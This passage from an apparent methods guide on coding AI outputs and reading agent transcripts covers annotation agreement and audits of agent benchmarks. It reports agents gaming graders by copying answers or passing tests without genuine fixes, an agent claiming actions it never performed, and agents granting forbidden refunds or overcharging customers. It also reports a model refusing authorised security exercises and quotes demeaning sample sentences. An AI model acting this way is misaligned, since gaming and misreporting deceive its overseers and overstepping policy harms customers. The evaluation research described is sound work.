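The clerk's codes came from the transcripts, which researchers call an inductive approach. A deductive codebook starts from a theory or an existing list. Inductive reading can turn up things nobody expected, but only if they occur in the sample and the reader recognizes them. A theory can supply codes for things missing from the sample.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research, including Wallach, used theory to categorize demeaning text and related harms. Speech act theory, which goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, separates three aspects of an utterance. In "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the words and their order. The illocution is what the speaker does with them, which here is to make a request. The perlocution is the effect, such as somebody passing the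 salt.

Corvi and colleagues treat a chatbot's output as an illocutionary act and any harm as its perlocutionary effect. They do not credit the chatbot with intentions; what matters is how people take its words. A representational harm occurs when an output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. Three kinds of act can do this:

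- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and treats the shared trait as a mark of genuine membership ("Gay men are not very masculine").
- Demeaning disempowers a group by setting it apart, without making any trait a test of membership ("Obviously bisexuals are messed up").
- Erasing ignores or denies differences that matter socially ("There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing").

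The researchers divided these into 36 patterns, of which 4 are stereotyping, 20 demeaning and 12 erasing. To make the list more complete, they used the philosopher John Searle's classes of speech act, which include statements, instructions, and commitments such as promises and threats. Someone who collects examples of demeaning text may find mostly statements, and using these classes can remind them to look also for instructions to avoid a group and threats to harm it.

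Corvi and colleagues tried their definitions on items from FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI responses that people had labeled for stereotyping and demeaning. FairPrism's annotators agreed poorly on "Keep your daughters locked up!", and its definitions do not clearly cover instructions. In the new taxonomy, the sentence counts as advocating that people treat a group like children, animals or objects. FairPrism classes "Sally is terrible at math" as somewhat stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues do not consider it stereotyping, because it does not connect Sally's arithmetic to any group or even establish that Sally is human. A man's remark that he looks at women as he looks at Ferraris, admiring what he can never get, is both stereotyping and demeaning under their definitions but neither in FairPrism.

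The taxonomy gives annotators a reason for each of these decisions, which a vague definition does not. Corvi and colleagues also expect it to improve agreement, but they did not test this. Agreement seems doubtful without training in cases like the Ferrari example, where the reading depends on several inferences about what the comparison implies. A codebook drawn from theory therefore needs a pilot as much as any other. Under the paper's instructions for turning the taxonomy into annotation guidelines, the team first decides who will annotate, how detailed the labels will be and which groups to include. It then defines its terms, even ones like "animal" and "inanimate object", and finally tests and revises the guidelines.

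The theory also helps exclude codes that people could not apply just by reading outputs. An earlier list of representational harms included "lack of public participation", meaning that people become less able to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues classify this as an effect on people, which researchers would have to measure by studying people over time.

### An audit that read the benchmarks

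The best-known inductive codebook in this area comes from *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), for which Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues read the test items in four stereotype benchmarks. Crowdworkers wrote StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which check whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative. Researchers wrote WinoBias and Winogender, which check whether a system links "he" and "she" to occupations in a stereotyped way.

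The title comes from a StereoSet item on race. The item begins with "I really like Norweigan salmon" (misspelled in the original), and the model then has to prefer one of two sentences about an exchange student, who is a star either of art shows and plays or of the football team. Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, and here it describes a fish that has nothing to do with either continuation. The answer still counts toward StereoSet's score, which is how often a model prefers the stereotype. An ideal model is supposed to do so 50% of the time.

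Four of the researchers independently read items from all the datasets, noted anything that seemed wrong, and merged their notes into one codebook. They worked inductively because a ready-made list would have contained only problems people already knew about. Some of their codes concern what the benchmark is trying to measure. For example, a CrowS-Pairs item about Scottish and American racehorses involves no oppressed group. Other codes concern how the benchmark measures it, such as the code for pairs in which one sentence contradicts itself ("Vince was rich so he had very little money"). The researchers then labeled a random sample of 100 tests from each dataset, except for Winogender, where they labeled all 120 templates.

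| Benchmark | Tests with none of the faults | Tests with no faults or only basic ones, such as typos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StereoSet, fill in the blank | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choose the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The first column is strict because one missing comma can disqualify a test. Ignoring such slips barely changes the results, so the main problems are in the content. The sentences written by researchers did better than those written by crowdworkers, but they cover only gender and occupations. Blodgett and colleagues presented the percentages as a way to "gain intuition" about how common the faults are, and the samples are too small to support more than that.

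Some faults became visible only across a whole dataset. Most of the StereoSet tests meant to capture racial stereotypes name a country instead of a race. CrowS-Pairs contrasts "poor" with "white" at least 18 times, although a person can be both. No statistic computed from a model's answers would have revealed these faults, because a model produces a score for a meaningless pair just as it does for a good one.

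Researchers have since repaired the datasets, replaced them, and continued to use them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) cleaned up StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs before comparing them, and *StereoDetect* (2025) reworked part of StereoSet into a new dataset. For *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), two annotators independently checked StereoSet items for six of the faults, so a later team applied deductively a codebook that had been built inductively. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (2025) cites the audit as a reason to distrust high bias scores on CrowS-Pairs. In November 2025, four years after the audit, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) still adopted StereoSet as "uniquely suited" to its goals, and *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) used both datasets to detect bias.

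### When to stop reading

Blodgett and colleagues warn that they have probably not found every problem. Qualitative researchers usually stop at saturation, when new cases no longer reveal anything new, but a run of such cases can also occur by chance. For random samples, that risk is easy to calculate.

Suppose that a type of failure occurs in a share *p* of all cases. A random case lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent random cases all lack it with probability

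(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure affects 2% of cases, the chance that a random sample contains no example of it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, for 50 cases and 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, for 150. For the 100 transcripts that Husain and Shankar suggest as a working pool, the chance would be about 13% if the pool were random.

The same formula shows how common a problem could be even if a reader never saw it. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a type of failure never appears in *n* random cases, we can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about 3/*n*. The former clerk read 40 random passes, so a problem she never saw could still affect up to about 7% of all passes. StereoSet's next-sentence tests scored 0 in 100, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

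These figures are for a single type of failure. Finding every type takes more reading, because the reader could miss any of them. If there are ten independent types, each in 2% of cases, a reader of 150 cases has a 39% chance of missing at least one. The formula also assumes that she recognizes every failure she reads. If she notices only half of them, her chance of missing a given type in those 150 cases rises from 5% to 22%.

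Reading at random is impractical for finding very rare failures. To be reasonably sure that harmful advice occurs in fewer than 0.1% of a medical chatbot's replies, the rate that Reiter considers unacceptable, someone would have to read about 3,000 replies and find no harmful advice. Evaluators can look for rare failures where they expect them, or search with software, but they then need a separate random sample to estimate the rate. A sensible stopping rule for building a codebook is to decide how rare a failure the team is willing to miss, divide three by that frequency to get the approximate number of replies to read, and continue if new types of failure are still appearing at the end.

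### Agreement beyond chance

With the codebook frozen, suppose that two coders label 200 outputs as harmful or not harmful. The figures are invented.

| | Coder B: harmful | Coder B: not harmful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Coder A: harmful** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Coder A: not harmful** | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. But most outputs are harmless, and two people who each labeled 10% of them harmful at random would also agree most of the time. They would both choose "harmful" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and "not harmful" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the coders used:

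kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The coders agreed that 10 outputs were harmful and disagreed about another 20. The harm rate in the sample is therefore anywhere from 5% to 15%, depending on how many of those 20 are counted as harmful.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the code is. If the coders had agreed on 90 harmful and 90 harmless outputs and disagreed on the same 20, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80. With rare categories, a few disagreements can push such a statistic close to zero. In *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by war, reviewers flagged faulty items, and Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero even though a measure less sensitive to rare categories showed high agreement. The low alpha does not prove that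 the reviewers were careless, and they could have agreed often without being able to recognize a bad item. *WarBias* warns that an item two reviewers accepted may still have problems that a third would notice.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of coders, with missing data, and with ordered scales. On an ordered scale, it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In the example above, alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. A negative value means the coders disagree more than chance would predict.

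Researchers set different thresholds for acceptable agreement. On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.44 is "moderate", but McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) note in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* that Landis and Koch themselves called their divisions "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff asks for at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and the two invented coders miss both. Teams should report the counts for each code along with the coefficient, because a good average can hide a code that coders apply inconsistently. High agreement also doesn't show that the coding is correct, since two coders whose guidelines omit slurs can agree perfectly and still miss every slur.

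### Whether disagreement is error

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement, which have different remedies. If annotators misunderstood the task or did it badly, they need clearer instructions and quality control. If the policy is ambiguous, someone has to rewrite it. A ban on "offensive language", for example, doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it. If annotators hold different values, the developers have to decide whose view should count, or how to accommodate several. The usual responses to disagreement, training annotators better or taking a majority vote, make sense if one of the annotators is simply wrong.

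To study such differences, researchers need many ratings of the same item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate each of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters came from several age and ethnic groups. The researchers removed 19 of them for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

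In-house safety experts also labeled the conversations, and their label differed from the majority vote in 34% of cases. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in only 4% the reverse. Individual slips mostly cancel out in a vote of about a hundred people, so this imbalance suggests that the experts were applying a different standard, though it does not show whose standard is better. Aroyo and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of belief from noise caused by careless raters, bad task design or unclear items.

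Oesterling and colleagues later tried to do so with the same data. For each rater, they fitted a simple set of rules that predicts the person's labels from features of the conversation, such as whether the chatbot asks a follow-up question. They then compared these rules with a set fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a failure to follow instructions, because the task was to judge the chatbot's last reply. The mistake may have been easy to make, because although the screen highlighted the last reply, Aroyo and colleagues describe most of the questions as being about what the *conversation* contains.

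Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled such replies safe, and Oesterling and colleagues think the policy didn't settle either case. They also found differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot kindly steered the talk toward Mount Everest. Millennials tended to rate this reply as unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. Such examples are worth investigating for a policy team, but each concerns very few conversations, and the researchers don't claim that age or education causes the difference.

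Demographic groups are a rough substitute for what people believe. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier studies found raters' moral values and individual habits predict their safety labels better than broad demographics, though this data is more expensive to collect. Narrower demographic groups can be better substitutes. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, used an index that exceeds 1 when a group's members agree with one another more than with outsiders. The index was 1.03 for Generation Z as a whole and 1.38 for its Black members.

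Experts with similar training also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. Although the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing together and discussing their differences, their reliability was poor on every scale. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed more on responses about suicide than on responses about attention-deficit disorder.

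Agreement was lowest on the boundaries scale, which rated how clearly the AI explained its limits (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20). One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterward, C explained that a response could earn a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. For A, it was enough that a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

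Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement is an irreducible conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. The interviews make carelessness an unlikely explanation, and a mean of 3 would represent neither psychiatrist's opinion. But "irreducible" is too strong, because the scale combined two things that a codebook could separate: whether the response identifies itself as coming from an AI, and whether it refers the user to a professional. Both psychiatrists could probably code these alike. They would still disagree about whether the reminder is necessary, but they would be disagreeing about a clinical standard that a developer can state and defend, rather than about what the responses contain. A single calibration session with three people also cannot show that further work on the rubric would have failed. The paper's account of C's outlook is also unclear,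 because it describes the harm scales in two opposite ways, and C's high scores on them could mean either more harm or less.

To sort out disagreements, a team can have people rate some of the same items again after a few weeks. If a rater contradicts her own earlier label, she is probably guessing, or the item is unclear. If she is consistent but differs from the others, the team should read the disputed items with her and ask for her reasons. If clearer wording resolves the disagreement, the cause was ambiguity. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on evaluating medical AI, adds that disagreement may also arise because only some of the experts caught a real danger. In that case, a majority vote would discard the most valuable label.

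If the disagreement persists, evaluators can report how many people in each group chose each label. For safety policies, Oesterling and colleagues suggest an alternative, which is to add the rules of under-represented groups to the rules fitted to the majority's labels, so that the policy flags anything that one of these groups considers harmful. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it can only make a policy stricter, so it wouldn't help a group that considers frank talk about its own health or sexuality safe.

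### The case against agreement statistics

Many qualitative researchers object to agreement statistics altogether. McDonald and colleagues reviewed papers from two leading human-computer interaction conferences, published from 2016 to 2018, and found that only about one in nine of the qualitative papers used these statistics. They argue that the statistics make no sense for many methods and can do harm.

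In some studies, researchers develop codes as a way of thinking about the material rather than as a result. A researcher who spent months with the people she writes about may understand her field notes as no second coder could. Interviews do not divide naturally into units to compare, and where the researcher divides them can change what they mean. Pressure to agree also favors codes that are easy to agree on. If one member of a team recognizes an insult because she has heard it all her life, teammates seeking consensus may talk her out of the most important observation in the study.

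*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a methods guide, has each study choose between two approaches. Researchers who use a fixed codebook should report agreement between coders. Those who use reflexive thematic analysis, which relies on the researcher's own interpretation, should instead show how they reached that interpretation, with an audit trail and an account of their own influence on the analysis. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) lists other standards, such as whether readers can see the finding for themselves in the quoted material. In a recent follow-up, *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) analyzed 919 publications that cite the 2019 guidelines. Their results suggest that many researchers still mix the two approaches, and they criticize "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" that stand in for an explanation of how the researchers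 arrived at their interpretation.

Krippendorff takes the opposite view, writing that without convincing reliability tests, "doubts prevail as to what these data mean" (quoted in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement*, 2020). He is right about evaluations that report a rate, because a claim that 5% of outputs are harmful is worth little if another trained coder would have made it 15%. McDonald and colleagues agree, recommending agreement measures when researchers apply an existing codebook, need consistency among several coders, or want to report quantitative results. Their objections apply to the earlier stage, when nobody yet knows what the codes should be.

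Husain and Shankar want one person to take the notes, while Busetto and colleagues want at least two coders. Their advice is easier to reconcile if we separate finding a problem from measuring how often it happens. The former clerk can discover on her own that the agent pushes store credit, and calculating a kappa wouldn't help her do so. Before the shop publishes a figure for how often it happens, a second person should use her codebook to code fresh transcripts without talking to her, and see how far the two counts differ.

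## Reading agent transcripts to learn what a pass rate means

The former clerk read the transcripts and found that the shop's 82% pass rate included some runs that should have failed and excluded some that should have passed. Researchers who read transcripts from published benchmarks have found both kinds of error, and some are large enough to change what a score means.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe three ways in which a pass rate can mislead:

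- It can misstate what an agent is able to do. In CORE-Bench, agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated the accuracy of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, by 17%.
- It can fail to predict how useful the agent will be at work. The people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.
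- It can hide unsafe actions. In a simulated airline, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A pass rate gives that run the same zero as one in which the agent politely gives up.

The researchers built this list by closely reading hundreds of transcripts from public leaderboards and grouping the anomalies by thematic analysis. Two of the groups matched old distinctions in measurement theory. Internal validity concerns whether a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity concerns whether that ability carries over to other settings. The third group, unacceptable conduct behind a capable performance, fitted neither, so they gave it its own category. They then compared the list with failures reported by four safety-testing organizations,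 but two of those organizations employ coauthors of the paper, so this check is only partly independent. The list shows only that each problem occurs, which is why a closer study of a single benchmark is useful.

### Faulty tasks in an airline benchmark

The benchmark they chose resembles the shop's own test. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer while the agent under test follows a written company policy and uses tools to look up and change records. At the end, a program compares the database with the state that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the transcript study, praises this check for "eliminating subjectivity in outcome assessment". The program always gives the same result for the same final database, but that result is wrong whenever the recorded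 state is wrong.

Yao and colleagues also introduced the usual score, pass^k, a strict measure of the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs at a task, its pass^5 on that task is only 50%, because 126 of the 252 possible groups of five runs consist entirely of successes.

Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 agents on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, a pattern that suggests something is wrong with the task. They developed a rubric from the transcripts of those tasks and had two language models apply it. They then checked the tasks by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50.

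| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recorded answer conflicts with the written policy | 9 | The answer requires a cancellation for a customer who has no qualifying reason, such as illness or bad weather. |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer confuses the direction of a flight. |
| The database or the grading contains an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price. |

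When they removed these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' capability by nearly half.

The higher score after the correction is not evidence that the removed tasks were faulty. If the first average covers all 50 tasks and the second covers the remaining 25, the average agent reliably passed 50 × 0.208 = 10.4 tasks before the correction and 25 × 0.400 = 10.0 tasks after it. Agents therefore passed an average of only 0.4 of the 25 faulty tasks, a rate of 0.4 / 25 = 1.6%. The score nearly doubled because the number of tasks halved while the number passed barely changed. Removing the 25 hardest tasks from a benchmark with no faults could have the same effect. The increase also doesn't show how agents would do on repaired versions of the faulty tasks, which could be harder or easier than the rest.

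The evidence that the tasks were faulty comes from the reading, and a second reading largely supports it. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, 20 of which were also on the first list. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, or 82% (Cohen's kappa = 0.64). Between 20 and 29 tasks are faulty, depending on whether one counts those flagged by both teams or by either. Either way, the original score is a poor measure of what these agents can do.

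### Faults that raise the score

A search that starts with tasks agents nearly always fail will mostly find faults that cause failures. The rubric had the same bias, because its first step excluded every run that the benchmark had not marked as a failure. None of the 25 faults on the list lets an agent pass when it has done nothing to earn it.

The benchmark has such faults. In some tasks the customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, so the correct response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that ends every conversation immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks, for any value of *k*. This score is equivalent to 19 of the 50 tasks and is well above the 13 agents' average of 20.8%. The problem persists in the successor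 benchmark, where *Veritas* (2026), a study of the programs that check agents' work, found 24 airline tasks on which the check cannot distinguish a correct run from inaction.

The corrected figure of 40.0% may therefore still include undeserved passes. Correcting only the faults that lower a score leaves it too high, and the simplest safeguard is to read some of the successful transcripts as well.

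Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for problems in successful runs. They ran three models on the airline tasks and a set of retail tasks, and had a language model check every run against six conditions, such as whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly and did what it claimed to have done. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, between 27% and 78% of the successes violated at least one condition. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but Kimi led by 27% to 16% when only successes with no violations counted.

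The researchers read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94% of them. A few were artifacts of the simulation. The simulated customer sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act, and the unchanged database counted as a pass. GPT-5 also tended to agree to an action and then not perform it, as the shop's agent did with the 14 missing refunds.

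The 78% figure may make the problem sound worse than it is, because a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. They read only the successes that the language model had flagged, so they don't know how many violations it missed.

### Similar scores, different behavior

Two agents can have the same pass rate and fail in different ways. In 13 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, the simulated customer is instructed to press for something the policy forbids. A language model marked the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

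An airline would want to know this before choosing between them, since customers will keep pushing once they learn that it works. The researchers predict that some of these agents would "likely degrade catastrophically" among users who push back. They base this forecast on 13 tasks and a scripted customer, and a fourfold difference on so few tasks can come from a small number of incidents. The result is a good reason to test persuasion with more tasks and real people.

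### Refusals recorded as failures

The models' behavior, rather than the faulty tasks seen in the airline study, lowered the score in a study by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025) covers nine models from two developers. Each model made 10 attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity exercises, which produced 6,390 transcripts. In each exercise the agent had to find a hidden string by breaking into a practice system. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once.

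UK AISI first read a sample of failed runs from ten exercises. One model, called B4, kept refusing to do the task and entered its refusals in the tool for submitting answers. After noticing this, the team measured how common it was. About 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages each, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of the same apology. B4 used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It did not engage with the task in at least 30% of those attempts, and UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 was able to solve those exercises.

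Counting refusals as failures can lead an institute to underestimate how dangerous a model could be. If someone later finds a way around the refusals, a model with a low score may turn out to be good at hacking. The refusals do belong in the score when the institute wants to measure something else, such as how much help an ordinary user would get.

Other models tried for a while and then stopped. In ten unsolved exercises, three models declared the task impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. A fourth quit with a letter addressed to "My dearest friend". These models might have solved more exercises with a different prompt, but the team did not fix the problems and rerun the exercises, so the size of the effect is unknown. The initial reading covered only failures, so it would not have revealed undeserved successes. The team would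 have liked a stricter reading protocol, with a sampling plan and a standard way to record what each transcript contained.

### Shortcuts, leaked answers and broken tools

Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on more kinds of work. They ran agents based on nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then used a language model to search the transcripts from four of the benchmarks for particular behaviors, and people checked samples of what it flagged.

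An agent that comes with τ-bench had sample conversations in its prompt, and some of these were taken from the test. The researchers noticed only after spending $1,000 on runs, and they discarded all of that agent's results. The $2,010 charge and several other costly mistakes, including a $200 refund where $100 was due, come from the same agent, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

The study also shows why evaluators should compare failed runs with successful ones before deciding what caused a failure. On CORE-Bench, agents misused a tool in 90% of failed runs, but also in 84% of successful ones. Obstacles in the test environment, such as software that would not install, are a more likely cause, because they appeared in 40% of failures and 11% of successes. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether removing an obstacle would have led to success or only to the next mistake.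 To find out, they would have had to restart each run from the point of failure with the error corrected, which they could not afford.

It is also debatable whether those obstacles are faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) points out that setting up the software is part of what CORE-Bench is meant to test. The obstacles are legitimate if the score is used to show that an agent can install old research code, but they are a problem if it is used to show that the agent can reproduce a scientific result.

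Mohl and colleagues looked for four flaws: answers that the agent can find without doing the work, broken tools, unclear answer formats, and answers that are easy to guess. Language models flagged suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers graded a selection. They confirmed problems in several widely used benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, which had some flaws that raise its score and others that lower it. One task asks the agent to run three programs and report the label of a line in the resulting plot. The label also appears in the code that draws the plot, and an agent read it there without running anything. On other tasks, an agent that answers "light blue" fails because the recorded answer is "blue".

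Some cases stayed ambiguous after review. In a cybersecurity task, one agent apparently remembered a secret value from its training data and used it to succeed. The value was public, so a human expert might have known it too, and the reviewer recorded only a potential violation.

Outright cheating seems to distort scores less than one might expect, at least in the older evidence. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own records for agents that obtained a solution they were not supposed to have or satisfied the grading program without doing the task. People confirmed every successful case, and such cases were relatively rare on most benchmarks. Across 498 coding tasks, for example, the worst model passed five by satisfying the tests without a genuine fix, which raised its score by one percentage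 point. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. They do not change the score, but they matter to anyone deciding how far to trust the agent.

The cheating rate can be far higher where agents can look things up. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) includes 53 hand-labeled runs on a science benchmark. The agent copied the answer from a source in 38 of them and worked it out in only 12. These runs may not be typical, and they come from a different benchmark and a later period than CAISI's. But the difference is large enough that a low rate on one benchmark is no reason to assume a low rate on another.

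### Software fixes that pass the tests

A score can be accurate and still be a poor measure of usefulness. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and a program runs tests on it. In practice, the project's maintainers also have to accept a patch before it becomes part of the software.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Because maintainers sometimes disagree with one another, they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. The researchers divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half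 of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the maintainers' approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

The adjustment is fair, but it is based on only 47 human patches. The true baseline could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so an approval rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate between 43% and 63%. METR does not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. The conclusion that test results overstate approval does not depend on the adjustment, because the gap grows to 35 points without it.

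The maintainers also gave reasons for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These reasons showed progress that the approval rate did not. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, approval barely rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to being rejected only for their style, which is much easier to fix.

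METR does not describe this as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The tests rarely made the opposite error of rejecting a valid fix. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one of them.

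### Whether evaluators could skip the reading

Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, scores would mean what they appear to mean if benchmarks had correct recorded answers and no loopholes. But they doubt that designers can foresee everything a capable agent will try. The history of SWE-bench supports this doubt. People had screened SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tasks, but OpenAI later found enough problems to recommend a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

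Some of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed. The best models had reached 80.3% on a benchmark with about 70% sound tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI found the faults partly by examining models' attempts, so improving the benchmark involved reading transcripts.

Still, Kirgis and colleagues overstate their case when they call transcript analysis "the only mechanism" for verifying that evaluations measure what they claim. Running a trivial program was enough to discover, without reading any transcripts, that an agent can score 38% by doing nothing. Every benchmark developer could run such a program before publication. These checks are easy to run and catch the faults that someone has thought of, while reading transcripts is more useful for finding faults that no one anticipated.

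Judging an agent only by its outcome is reasonable when the outcome is all that anyone wants, as with a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. An agent that finds an unexpected shortcut to such a proof has still succeeded, and finding shortcuts is a skill. But people use benchmark scores to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and an agent that copied the answer to a test will be of little help with a problem nobody has solved. Many checks also cover only part of the outcome. For example, a program that checks only the final state of a database will pass an agent that updated it correctly but told the customer something false about her refund.

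The most serious objection is that reading takes too long. Many of the transcripts in the British study are longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, each takes 40 minutes, and all 6,390 would keep one person busy for more than two years. But a sample is enough. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if reviewers notice 80% of violations and find none in about 75 transcripts, they can be confident that fewer than 5% contain one. (This is the rule of three from the previous section, adjusted for imperfect readers: 3 / 75 / 0.8 = 5%.) Reading that many takes around 50 hours, which is a lot for a weekly test but reasonable for a published benchmark or a decision about releasing a model.

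Language models can do part of the reading. UK AISI paid about £30 to search 90 long transcripts for one type of statement, so searching all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,100. Critics reply that the model judging the transcripts can be as unreliable as the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specified behavior is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but in their own study the two language models flagged 35 and 33 of the airline tasks as faulty, while manual review flagged 25.

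CAISI recommends having a language model review all the transcripts first, because people doing spot checks easily miss rare behavior. The model's instructions should be broad enough that it flags too many transcripts, and people then read the ones it flags. They can easily remove false alarms, but they won't see the cases the model missed unless they also read some of the transcripts it did not flag.

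## Counting coded behavior at scale with language models

Suppose the shop has told its agent to mention cash before store credit and wants to know how often the agent still pushes credit. The agent has had 10,000 conversations since the change, far more than the former clerk can read. The shop can use a scanner, an automated detector that applies a code to transcripts. Some scanners are simple text searches, and others are language models with a rubric. A scanner can process thousands of transcripts quickly, but it makes mistakes, so the share it flags can be far from the share in which the behavior occurs.

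### Seven steps to a refusal scanner

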